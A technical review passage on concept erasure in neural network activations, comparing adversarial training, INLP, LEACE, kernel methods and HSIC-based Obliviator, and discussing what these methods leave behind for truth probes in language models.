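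A post-hoc attacker can also miss information, so its score, like the adversary's, is only a lower bound on what remains. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to predict the sensitive attribute, with no erasure. They then trained a one-layer network to approximate that network's features from the erased representation of the same input, and gave the result to the attacker. On UTKFace, the attacker's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the 62.2% it had without erasure. On Places365, it rose from 12.6% to 19.7%. The conversion used only the erased representation, so the information must have been there already.

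Adversarial training also requires examples in which the unwanted signal varies. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, from which no adversary could have learned to predict race. When they showed these classifiers faces of four races, an attacker still predicted race with 61% to 62% accuracy, about as well as for a classifier trained on all four races.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) report a more successful case in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained image classifiers to name the objects in one set of photographs (COCO) and the actions in another (imSitu). During training, an adversary tried to predict from a late layer whether the person pictured was a man or a woman. Afterwards, an attacker's accuracy at predicting this from the classifier's output scores fell from 70.5% to 64.9% on COCO and from 76.9% to 62.7% on imSitu. Main-task F1,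 which penalizes both missed and false labels, fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points.

Some of the remaining leakage comes from correlations between the true labels and gender, not from a failure of erasure. In COCO, photographs of plates show women more often than men, so even a perfect list of objects gives some information about gender. Wang and colleagues measured this by adding random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier, then training an attacker to predict gender from them. The attacker scored 60.4% on COCO and 56.0% on imSitu. Adversarial training cut the leakage above these baselines from 9.9 points to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu. The same correction would apply to a truth probe if most of the true answers in its data were "Yes". But the attackers here saw only output scores, and earlier layers may contain more information about gender.

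*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict a mouse's age from its gene expression. An adversary was trained to predict the mouse's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the dataset each sample came from. During training, the adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and its predictions correlated less and less with the true values, so the erasure seemed to have worked. But logistic regression could still recover considerable information about these attributes from the finished representation. Increasing the adversary's weight mostly reduced how much could be recovered, though not consistently.

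Some users of gradient reversal judge it by performance on the main task instead. *LLM-DetectAIve* (2024), a tool for detecting machine-written text, uses it to try to remove domain information from the language model RoBERTa's representation of the text. Detection improved, and the paper concludes that the representation is independent of the domain. But partly suppressing domain information could also improve detection, so the improvement doesn't establish independence.

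Assuming that a signal was erased is even riskier when the finding is how the main task responds to its suppression. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading*, suppressed one clinical variable at a time in a network that grades prostate cancer from scans. Suppressing prostate volume lowered the AUROC by 7.6 percentage points, so the training clearly removed something useful. Suppressing diabetes status made no significant difference. They interpret such a result as a sign that the network doesn't rely on the variable or barely encodes it, but the same result would occur if the encoder had kept the information in a form the adversary couldn't detect.

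### Why the adversary misses what the attacker finds

The signal remained even in the examples the adversary had trained on, so overfitting doesn't fully explain why a new classifier can recover it. Overfitting would mean that the encoder and adversary removed the signal from the training examples but not from new ones. The attackers that Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested entirely on the original training tweets should then have scored about 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

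As with the tweets, limited capacity can't explain the gap in the mouse experiment. Logistic regression found signals that an adversary with several layers could apparently no longer detect, even though that adversary got five updates for every two of the encoder's. The most likely reason is again that the adversary hadn't adapted to the latest encoder. Resetting the adversary or giving it a head start, as Elazar and Goldberg did, doesn't solve this, because neither keeps it at its optimum after each change to the encoder.

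Paul and colleagues offer a different explanation. If an attribute correlates with age, removing it completely makes age harder to predict, so the encoder keeps some of it. This can explain why a signal survives, but not why the adversary fails to detect it, because the adversary and logistic regression have the same access to whatever the encoder keeps for the main task.

Elazar and Goldberg hypothesize that rare words still reveal dialect after adversarial training because their vectors are updated too few times. An LSTM starts from a table containing one vector for each word, and training adjusts a word's vector only when the word appears, so the vector for a rare dialect word might keep its association with one group. Consistent with this, the tweets that nearly all the attackers classified correctly contained significantly rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly.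 But unusual spellings such as "Bestfrand" are also strong markers of dialect, so those tweets would be easier to classify anyway.

The word vectors contribute less to the leakage than the recurrent network does. Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors from one encoder with the recurrent network from another, where one encoder had high leakage and the other was trained against five adversaries. The adversarially trained encoder leaked 54.8% on its own, 59.3% with the leaky encoder's word vectors, and 67.8% with the leaky encoder's recurrent network.

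An encoder can also hide a signal by shrinking it. Suppose one coordinate of the edited activation is $ua$, where $a$ is the answer token (+1 or −1) and $u$ is a small positive number. An adversary that computes the score $k\,ua$ and starts from $k=0$ changes $k$ by $\mu u/2$ in its first step, where $\mu$ is the step size. The size of its score therefore grows by

$$\Delta(ku)=\frac{\mu u^2}{2}.$$

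If the encoder shrinks $u$ from 1 to 0.01, the adversary initially learns 10,000 times more slowly, even though the token is still perfectly recoverable. An attacker that trains for long enough, or rescales its inputs first, will recover it.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) observed similar shrinkage in a toy network trained without an adversary. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, then continued training the encoder on the other 15 outputs alone. The unwanted feature's contribution to the four numbers shrank to about an eightieth of its original size. A linear probe for the feature fell from an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.51, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.72.

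The details of the toy network suggest that the trees found the signal in the roughly one-fifth of inputs where none of the other 15 features is present. For those inputs, the four numbers are exactly zero unless the unwanted feature is there, so even a tiny value reveals it. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the compressed representation's original size, the trees' score also fell to 0.51. The experiment makes shrinkage a plausible cause of the gap between adversary and attacker, but nobody has shown that it happened in the tweet encoders.

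### From small encoders to truth probes

No published experiment appears to have adversarially erased answer tokens, prompt format or domain from a language model's activations and then fitted a truth probe to the result. Santos-Grueiro's adversarial fine-tuning used models of a suitable size, but for a different purpose.

The closest evidence on answer tokens comes from a linear method. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu projected out the direction that encodes the answer token and refitted the truth probe, and the results barely changed. The probe may never have relied on the token, or the token may still have been available in some other form. We can't tell which from the probe's score alone.

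*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model is being tested or used normally. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got close to 100% by relying on the format of the prompt. The study addressed this by collecting data in which format and context disagree, rather than by erasing the format signal.

Ying and colleagues used concept erasure to separate truth directions that work across domains from those that work only in some. *TruthPrInt* (2025) projects activations from different datasets and models into a shared subspace before applying a detector for hallucinations (descriptions of objects that aren't in an image). This makes the detector work better on new data, but that is again a result on the main task.

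*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides the best evidence from language models on how much a probe still depends on a nuisance signal after erasure, though it concerns neither truth nor adversarial training. One of Klein's probes used Qwen2.5-7B's activations to predict whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse. In the training data, the person's gender matched the occupation 90% of the time. Changing only the gender in the test biographies moved the score of an ordinary logistic-regression probe by 22% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. When Klein projected out the gender directions before fitting the probe, the shift was 7%. Linear erasure therefore removed about two-thirds of the dependence here, even though the two probes' AUROCs were practically the same.

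An adversary performing at chance doesn't establish that the signal has been erased from an encoder of any size, including a language model. The percentages from the small encoders don't carry over to language models, because some differences between the settings would raise them and others would lower them.

Answer-token identity may be easier to erase than dialect. It has only two values, the researcher knows where the token appears, and there are no rare spellings to miss. If the encoder is a map on frozen activations, the researcher can also store the activations once and retrain the adversary with little compute after each change to the map. This might close much of the gap between the adversary and the attacker, but that is an untested guess.

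On the other hand, a large pretrained model probably has more to erase. Elazar and Goldberg also attacked DeepMoji, an encoder trained without any attempt at erasure to predict emojis in 1.2 billion tweets. New classifiers predicted race from its representations with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the small sentiment encoder. A network trained specifically to predict race reached 83.9%.

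Sets of labelled true and false statements are also usually much smaller than 160,000 examples. With activations of 4,096 entries, a linear adversary can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one. On a dataset that small, the adversary can score 100% in training without finding any real signal, and the reversed gradient may then push the encoder to remove noise instead of the answer token.

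## What does linear erasure guarantee, and what does it leave behind?

Linear erasure uses the means and covariances of the activations to compute a single edit that prevents every linear classifier, not just a particular adversary, from detecting the nuisance signal. Nonlinear classifiers may still detect it, and the guarantee weakens on new data.

### From repeated projection to a formula

Elazar and Goldberg, who ran the tweet experiments, also helped to develop an early linear method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round of INLP trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the unwanted signal, and then removes the activation's component along $w$:

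$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w .$$

The rounds continue until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing.

One round is often not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose the yes/no data is again balanced, with $a$ for the answer token and $t$ for truth, and the activation is $h=(t,\;t+a)$. A linear classifier with $w=(-1,1)$ recovers the token perfectly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. Removing that direction leaves both coordinates equal to $t+a/2$. This still averages $1/2$ for "Yes" and $-1/2$ for "No", and a new linear classifier can predict the token with 75% accuracy. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases truth as well as the token.

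R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) replaces the rounds with one minimax game, like adversarial training but with a linear classifier and a linear encoder:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\max_{P}\;E\big[\ell(w\cdot Ph+b,\;a)\big].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the classifier's error, and $P$ is an orthogonal projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. In the example, the best $P$ deletes the second coordinate and leaves $(t,0)$, which preserves the truth coordinate. Finding $P$ usually requires a gradient-based search.

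In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with a formula. In the example, LEACE produces $(t,t)$, which removes the token but keeps the part of the second coordinate that came from truth. The average squared change to the activation is 1, compared with 2 for the edit to $(t,0)$.

The difference is much larger in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (18 tags such as noun and verb) from one layer at a time of the language model BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. The extra deletions also changed which layer appeared to matter most. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE damaged them most at layer 11.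 When 360 dimensions are gone, it's hard to tell whether the damage comes from losing parts of speech or from losing other information deleted with them.

They also compared the methods on erasing a person's gender from representations of their biography. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long.

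### Why equal means are enough

Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier predicts the class label better than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the class label. The result covers all convex losses, including cross-entropy and squared error.

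The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Let $s=w\cdot h'+b$ be any linear score computed from the edited activation $h'$. Among examples with the same label $z$,

$$E[\ell(s,z)\mid z]\;\ge\;\ell\big(E[s\mid z],\,z\big)=\ell\big(w\cdot E[h'\mid z]+b,\;z\big).$$

If every class has the same mean, then $E[h'\mid z]=E[h']$, and the right-hand side is the loss of the constant score $w\cdot E[h']+b$. Therefore, the linear classifier does no better than a constant guess.

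For the converse, suppose that a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. Code the answer as $y=1$ for "Yes" and $y=0$ for "No", and let $p$ be the share of "Yes" answers. The best constant guess gives "Yes" the probability $p$, and at that point the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$E[(p-y)h']=p\,\big(E[h']-E[h'\mid y=1]\big).$$

If this weren't zero, a small step in $w$ would lower the loss, so the means must be equal. The covariance between $h'$ and $y$ is the same expression with its sign reversed, so it is zero under the same condition.

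### The LEACE formula

Many edits give every class the same mean. Replacing every activation with zeros would do it, but would also erase truth. LEACE chooses the affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) that changes the activations least. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of its entries, and $\Sigma_{hz}$ the covariances between those entries and the label. The formula is

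$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu),\qquad W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{hz}$, and the superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse but ignores directions in which the activations never vary. The calculation has four steps:

1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by $W$, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
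2. Project: keep only the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the signal.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by $W^{+}$ to return to the original scale.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

For a signal with two values, $\Sigma_{hz}$ is a single vector, $\sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h)=h-\sigma\,\frac{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}.$$

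The fraction is a linear estimate of the signal, up to scale, and $\sigma$ is the direction in which the activation shifts when the signal changes. For $h=(t,t+a)$, the estimate is the second coordinate minus the first, which equals $a$, and $\sigma=(0,1)$, so LEACE subtracts $a$ from the second coordinate. INLP uses the same direction, $(-1,1)$, to detect the token, but it subtracts along that direction instead of along $\sigma$, which leaves a trace.

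LEACE deletes at most $k-1$ dimensions for a signal with $k$ values, so for "Yes" and "No" it deletes one dimension out of 4,096. The researcher needs labels to fit the edit but not to apply it. If the label is known for every example, as it usually is with answer tokens, an oracle version of LEACE can make an even smaller edit by subtracting the mean of each example's class and adding back the overall mean.

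### A guarded activation that reveals the answer

Now suppose the activation is $h=(2a,\,t,\,q)$, where $q$ is the correct answer and the four cases are equally common. The three coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4, 1 and 1. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving $(a,t,q)$. Only the first coordinate covaries with $a$, so the projection gives $(a,0,0)$. Unwhitening turns this into $(2a,0,0)$, and subtracting that from $h$ leaves $(0,t,q)$.

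| Answer | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Product $tq$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True "Yes" | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| False "Yes" | (2, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | 1 |
| True "No" | (−2, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| False "No" | (−2, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Before the edit, the first coordinate identifies the token. Afterwards, the mean activation is $(0,0,0)$ for both answers, so logistic regression learns weights of zero and gives "Yes" a probability of 50% every time. But the product of the last two coordinates is still exactly $a$, so the edited activation contains as much information about the token as the original, even though LEACE's guarantee holds.

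The guarantee applies to loss rather than accuracy. In the table, the linear rule that guesses "Yes" only when $t+q>1$ is right in three cases out of four. Its one mistake, the false "Yes", lies far on the wrong side of the cutoff, and a convex loss penalises that mistake enough to cancel the benefit of the correct guesses. Equal means don't force the AUROC to be 0.5 either. If a score is always 0 for "No", but −1 for three-quarters of "Yes" answers and 3 for the rest, both answers average 0 but the AUROC is 0.25. Someone who measures only accuracy or AUROC could therefore conclude that LEACE has failed even when the means are exactly equal.

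A linear truth probe trained on guarded activations gives "Yes" and "No" answers the same average score. This removes an overall preference for one token, but the score can still depend on the token. For example, the probe $t+q/2$ scores a true "Yes" at 1.5, a true "No" at 0.5, a false "No" at −0.5 and a false "Yes" at −1.5. Answering "Yes" instead of "No" raises the score of a true answer by 1 and lowers the score of a false one by 1, so the effect averages to zero.

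Something similar seems to happen in the biography experiment. Belrose and colleagues measured how differently a profession classifier recognised men and women who did the same job. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158 and accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. The refitted classifier is the closer parallel to a truth probe, because researchers normally train the probe after erasure. Gender and profession are correlated in these biographies, and correlated signals cause further problems. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that the AUROC for an erased attribute was still 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE, among examples that shared the same value of the property to be preserved.

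### Erasing language and source from document embeddings

The most extensive recent tests of LEACE use document embeddings, which represent each document as a single vector. Search engines treat documents with similar vectors as similar in meaning, but the vectors also encode language and source. A German summary of a court case can therefore be closer to other German summaries than to its Italian version.

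Equalising the means corrects much of this. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) pooled Swiss court summaries in two languages, used LEACE to erase the language signal from their embeddings, and then used each summary to search for its counterpart in the other language. With the embedding model E5-large, erasure raised the share of searches that ranked the correct counterpart first from 17.5% to 82.6% for German and Italian, and from 83.1% to 98.3% for French and Italian, which were already closer together. A smaller model, MiniLM, improved only from 0.3% to 2.3% on German and Italian, presumably because its original vectors captured little shared meaning across languages.

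Erasing the source also helped to group US policy documents by topic when newspaper articles, executive orders and summaries of congressional bills were pooled. Cluster purity (the extent to which each group covers a single topic) improved for all ten models, rising from 0.330 to 0.483 for one of them. Fan and colleagues then applied the erasers to legal and news search tasks that hadn't been used to fit them, and average performance didn't fall.

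LEACE helped most when the embeddings' direction of greatest variance explained a large share of their total variance. That direction often corresponded to the unwanted signal. For German and French summaries, it separated the two languages almost perfectly. LEACE didn't help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues attribute this to having too many categories for the number of articles. An average over a few articles is also a poor estimate of an outlet's true mean.

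Better search doesn't establish that all traces of language are gone. Similarity between two vectors is sensitive to a constant offset between languages, so removing that offset can improve search even if other traces remain. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026), a later study by two of the same researchers and others, tested for those traces. In most of the tests, the researchers fitted LEACE on half the documents, then trained and tested new classifiers on the other half.

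On the half of the documents used to fit LEACE, the covariance between embeddings and labels fell to a few millionths of its original size, and the remainder was rounding error. On the other half, logistic regression could still predict the language of Swiss summaries with an AUROC of 0.577 (averaged over German, French and Italian), the source of US Supreme Court summaries with 0.615, and the source of policy documents with 0.658. All three had been above 0.99 before erasure. LEACE removed most of the linear signal, but its exact guarantee didn't carry over to new documents.

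This limit could matter more for truth probes, because language-model activations have more entries than these embeddings, which had 384. Suppose a researcher fits LEACE to $n$ examples of each answer, with activations of $d$ entries. Sampling error makes the estimated difference between the two means slightly wrong in every direction, and LEACE removes the estimated difference instead of the true one. In whitened coordinates, the difference that remains has a squared length of about $2d/n$. If the activations are roughly normally distributed and the original signal was strong, the best possible linear classifier on new data has

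$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\big(\sqrt{d/n}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 entries and 10,000 examples of each answer, that is about 0.74. With 100,000 examples of each, it is 0.58. A real attacker has to learn the remaining difference from limited data of its own, so it would usually do worse. Contrast pairs should also shrink the error, since the "Yes" and "No" versions share a question, and most of the question's effect on the two means cancels out.

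More data doesn't help against nonlinear classifiers. Kiepura and colleagues also trained neural networks with two hidden layers to predict the language. The table gives the results for the Swiss summaries in all three languages. The last column is the share of searches that ranked the right counterpart in the top ten.

| Edit | Dimensions removed | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, neural network | Counterpart in top ten |
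|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49.2% |
| Direction of greatest variance | 1 | 0.906 | 0.997 | 89.7% |
| LEACE with language labels | 2 | 0.577 | 0.923 | 96.9% |
| LEACE with automatic clusters as labels | 2 | 0.577 | 0.924 | 96.9% |
| LEACE with learned features | 32 | 0.615 | 0.838 | 91.6% |
| Top 22 or 23 directions of variance | 22–23 | 0.600 | 0.817 | 88.2% |

After LEACE with the true labels, search worked very well and logistic regression did little better than chance, but the neural network could still identify the language most of the time. The results for the Supreme Court summaries were similar, with an AUROC of 0.615 for logistic regression and 0.880 for the neural network.

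All the edits except LEACE with language labels are label-free. For the automatic clusters, an algorithm grouped the embeddings without seeing their languages, and LEACE then erased group membership. The results almost exactly matched those of the labelled version because the groups corresponded closely to the three languages. The label-free version was less reliable on the Supreme Court summaries, where logistic regression reached 0.699 after erasure.

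The learned features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding with a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Erasing 32 of their directions left less for the neural network to find than LEACE with the correct labels did, but slightly more for logistic regression, probably because this edit removed more of the embedding. Deleting the 22 or 23 directions of greatest variance changed the embeddings by a similar amount and reduced the neural network's AUROC even further, to 0.817, but made search worse. LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises the means, so it leaves most nonlinear traces untouched.

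Those traces don't have to involve a product like $tq$. If a coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often for "Yes" answers, and 3 or −3 equally often for "No" answers, both means are zero but its absolute value reveals the answer. German and Italian embeddings could easily still differ in spread or shape after LEACE has aligned their means, though the experiments don't establish which differences the networks used. Language affects nearly every word of a document, so it may leave more nonlinear traces than a single answer token does. Some other methods target nonlinear traces directly and have their own guarantees.

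### Later layers can bring a signal back

Linearly erasing a signal at one layer also doesn't guarantee that it stays erased at later layers. If a layer outputs $(0,t,q)$, a later layer can multiply $t$ by $q$ and write the answer token back into the activation in linear form. This matters for a truth probe that reads a later layer computed from the edited activation, but not for one that reads the edited activation directly.

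*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) tests linear erasure in AION-1, a model that takes in images and brightness measurements of a galaxy and processes them in 12 blocks. Each block has an attention sub-layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. The researchers applied LEACE to the first block's output to erase a measure of how spread out the galaxy's light is. They then trained linear probes to predict this measure and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the measure's variance that a probe explains.

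At the edited layer, $R^2$ fell from 0.903 to 0. The next attention sub-layer restored almost all of the linear signal, bringing $R^2$ to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. A control eraser, fitted to randomly shuffled labels, barely changed $R^2$ at the edited layer.

The 0 is unsurprising, because the eraser and the probe used the same 54,204 training galaxies. LEACE had removed all the linear signal within that sample, so the probe had nothing to learn. The return to 0.909 is a real finding, but its cause is unclear. Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average activation over a galaxy's 585 tokens, and LEACE's guarantee covers only that average. Individual tokens could still contain a linear signal, which attention could have recovered by taking a weighted average, without any nonlinear computation. Zhang and colleagues say their measurements don't establish whether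 the model recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one.

The erasure still had a lasting effect. At the end of the model, a probe for the galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, had an $R^2$ of 0.918 without any edit, 0.865 after the erasure and 0.908 with the shuffled-label control. The restored signal therefore did not fully replace the original, at least for predicting redshift.

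A language model can restore an erased answer token even more simply, by copying it from earlier in the text. If a researcher erases the token only from the activation at the last position, the next attention layer can copy it again from an earlier position where it appears. Erasing it at every position would block this copying at the edited layer, but would leave the nonlinear route open.

Concept scrubbing addresses this by applying LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues erase the signal from the first layer's input, run the edited activations through that layer, fit the next eraser to the output, and repeat this for each later layer. Each new eraser can then remove linear traces that the previous layer reintroduced. Fitting every eraser to the unedited model and applying them all at once could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

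They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.66. SAL, another eraser, also equalises the class means, but it uses an orthogonal projection and raised the loss to 3.26, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone. Both erasers guarantee linear guardedness, so that guarantee doesn't indicate how much useful information an edit destroys.

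Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make activations longer. In early scrubbing experiments, they kept growing at some layers until the model produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection where necessary, which still equalises the means. They have not shown that scrubbing works for signals much narrower than part of speech, and they call for tests of whether it changes a model's behaviour as expected.

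For truth probes, scrubbing has the same drawbacks as adversarial fine-tuning. It alters the model being probed, and erasing the upcoming answer at the final layer interferes with the answer the model gives. LEACE applied there would make the average gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores the same whichever answer the original model was going to give.

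## Can a method remove every trace, including nonlinear ones?

No method is yet guaranteed to remove every trace from real activations, although two recent ones have brought nonlinear attackers close to chance on some datasets. More thorough erasure also can't solve every problem for truth probes, because an activation with no information about the answer token can't fully preserve both whether that answer is true and what the correct answer is.

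### Linear erasure with more features

One way to catch nonlinear traces is to add nonlinear features to the activation and apply linear erasure to the longer list. A kernel makes this affordable. It is a formula for the similarity of two activations that equals the dot product of their feature lists, so nobody has to write the lists out. For activations with two entries, the polynomial kernel $k(x,y)=(1+x\cdot y)^2$ corresponds to six features:

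$$\phi(x)=\big(1,\;\sqrt2\,x_1,\;\sqrt2\,x_2,\;x_1^2,\;x_2^2,\;\sqrt2\,x_1x_2\big).$$

LEACE leaves the pair $(t,q)$ from the balanced yes/no example unchanged. Of the pair's six features, the first five have the same average for "Yes" and "No" answers, but the sixth is $\sqrt2\,tq=\sqrt2\,a$. Linear erasure on these features makes the sixth constant, so no linear classifier on the six can find the token. But the second and third features are still $\sqrt2\,t$ and $\sqrt2\,q$, and a classifier that multiplies them recovers the token. The erasure therefore protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features.

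At least two linear erasure methods have kernel versions. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces SAL, which deletes the directions that covary most with the signal, and its kernel version, kSAL. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) introduces a kernel version of R-LACE's minimax game.

With both methods, the edited features may not correspond to any activation. In the example, the edited list describes a point with coordinates $t$ and $q$ whose product is zero, which is impossible. kSAL passes the edited features to later classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues train a network to find an activation whose features are close to the edited ones.

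The test used GloVe word vectors, and the signal to erase was whether a word is associated with men or women. Before erasure, every kernel classifier tested was over 99% accurate. The table shows average accuracy after erasure. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial attacker with other settings | Network with one hidden layer |
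|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 97% |

The erasure mostly worked against the kernel it was designed for and failed almost completely against the others. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that changing a kernel's settings changes its features, so erasure with one polynomial kernel doesn't protect even against an attacker using a different polynomial kernel.

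### Measuring dependence with HSIC

If two groups of activations have the same average on every one of the Gaussian kernel's infinitely many features, their distributions are identical. The condition for complete erasure is therefore much like LEACE's, but with equal means over an infinite list of features. These features must be computed from the edited activation. Kernel erasure edits the feature list instead, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

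The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far a representation is from meeting the condition. In plain words, it looks for smooth functions of the activation that covary with functions of the label, and adds up the squared covariances. From $n$ examples, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ contains the kernel similarity of every pair of activations, $L$ contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. The estimate is large when examples with the same label tend to have similar activations. For a balanced yes/no signal, with label similarity $a_ia_j$, the population value is

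$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\tfrac14\,\big\|E[\phi(h')\mid a=+1]-E[\phi(h')\mid a=-1]\big\|^2 .$$

With the linear kernel $x\cdot y$, the HSIC between the pair $(t,q)$ and the answer is 0, which is equivalent to linear guardedness. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/4)$, it is 0.10, because the pairs for a "Yes" and a "No" answer always differ in exactly one coordinate, while the pairs for two "Yes" answers differ in both or neither. If the encoder keeps only $t$, the HSIC is 0 with either kernel.

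HSIC is sensitive to scale. Shrinking $(t,q)$ to a tenth of its size lowers the Gaussian HSIC value by a factor of about 4,000, although a classifier that rescales its inputs can still recover the token. An encoder could therefore lower HSIC without removing the token, much as it could slow down an adversary by shrinking the signal. To prevent this, the two HSIC-based methods below rescale each activation to a fixed length before computing HSIC.

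In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use the same distance between the two groups' average features, but allow only an orthogonal projection as the edit. The projection preserves distances within the subspace it keeps, but the method assumes that the unwanted information lies entirely in the directions it deletes. For $(t,q)$, the only one-dimensional projections that hide the token are those that keep $t$ alone or $q$ alone.

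### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a nonlinear encoder with HSIC in place of an adversary. Writing $z$ for the unwanted signal, $x$ for the original activation, $x_i$ for the encoder's current input and $y$ for the label of a task to preserve, the encoder minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(h',z)-\tau_x\mathrm{HSIC}(h',x)-\tau_i\mathrm{HSIC}(h',x_i)-\tau_y\mathrm{HSIC}(h',y).$$

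The unsupervised version omits the last term. HSIC is computed directly from a formula, so unlike an adversary, it needs no retraining when the encoder changes. The encoder therefore can't lower its loss by moving the signal faster than an adversary can learn.

Each iteration begins by training this encoder. The second step is to find functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to keep but have zero covariance with the unwanted signal in the kernel's feature space. An eigenvalue calculation gives these functions, and their values become the input to a new encoder. The repetition seems necessary, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder instead, with one or four hidden layers, both accuracies fell at first and then levelled off before erasure was complete.

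After each iteration, they trained new classifiers for the unwanted signal and for the task. Plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage. To test for leakage, they used three neural networks with two hidden layers each and seven Gaussian-kernel classifiers, and they reported the best result of the ten.

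The main tests used BERT's representations of biographies and tweets. The unwanted signal was gender in the biographies, where the task was to predict profession, and race in the tweets. On all three datasets, Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy to about what always guessing the most common class would give. The table shows how far above that level attackers scored after the best earlier method.

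| Task and unwanted signal | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of another user, race | 12 points | 12 points |
| Sentiment, race | 9 points | 13 points |
| Profession, gender | 8 points | 14 points |

The earlier methods included INLP, kSAL and two that fine-tune BERT during erasure. One of those two, Adversarial Scrubbing, trains BERT against an adversary. The fine-tuned column shows the best earlier result, so Adversarial Scrubbing left a margin of at least 12 points on every dataset. This fits Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments, which used a much smaller encoder.

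The amount of useful information lost through erasure varies a lot. With balanced data, Akbari and colleagues reduced race accuracy to 55% on representations from DeepMoji, the emoji-trained encoder, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one dialect group supplied 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the same level of erasure reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

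The final part of the erasure also takes the longest. On frozen BERT representations, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. On representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, complete erasure reduced profession accuracy only slightly if the encoder also had profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on how a model arranges the information, as well as on how gender and profession are related in the world.

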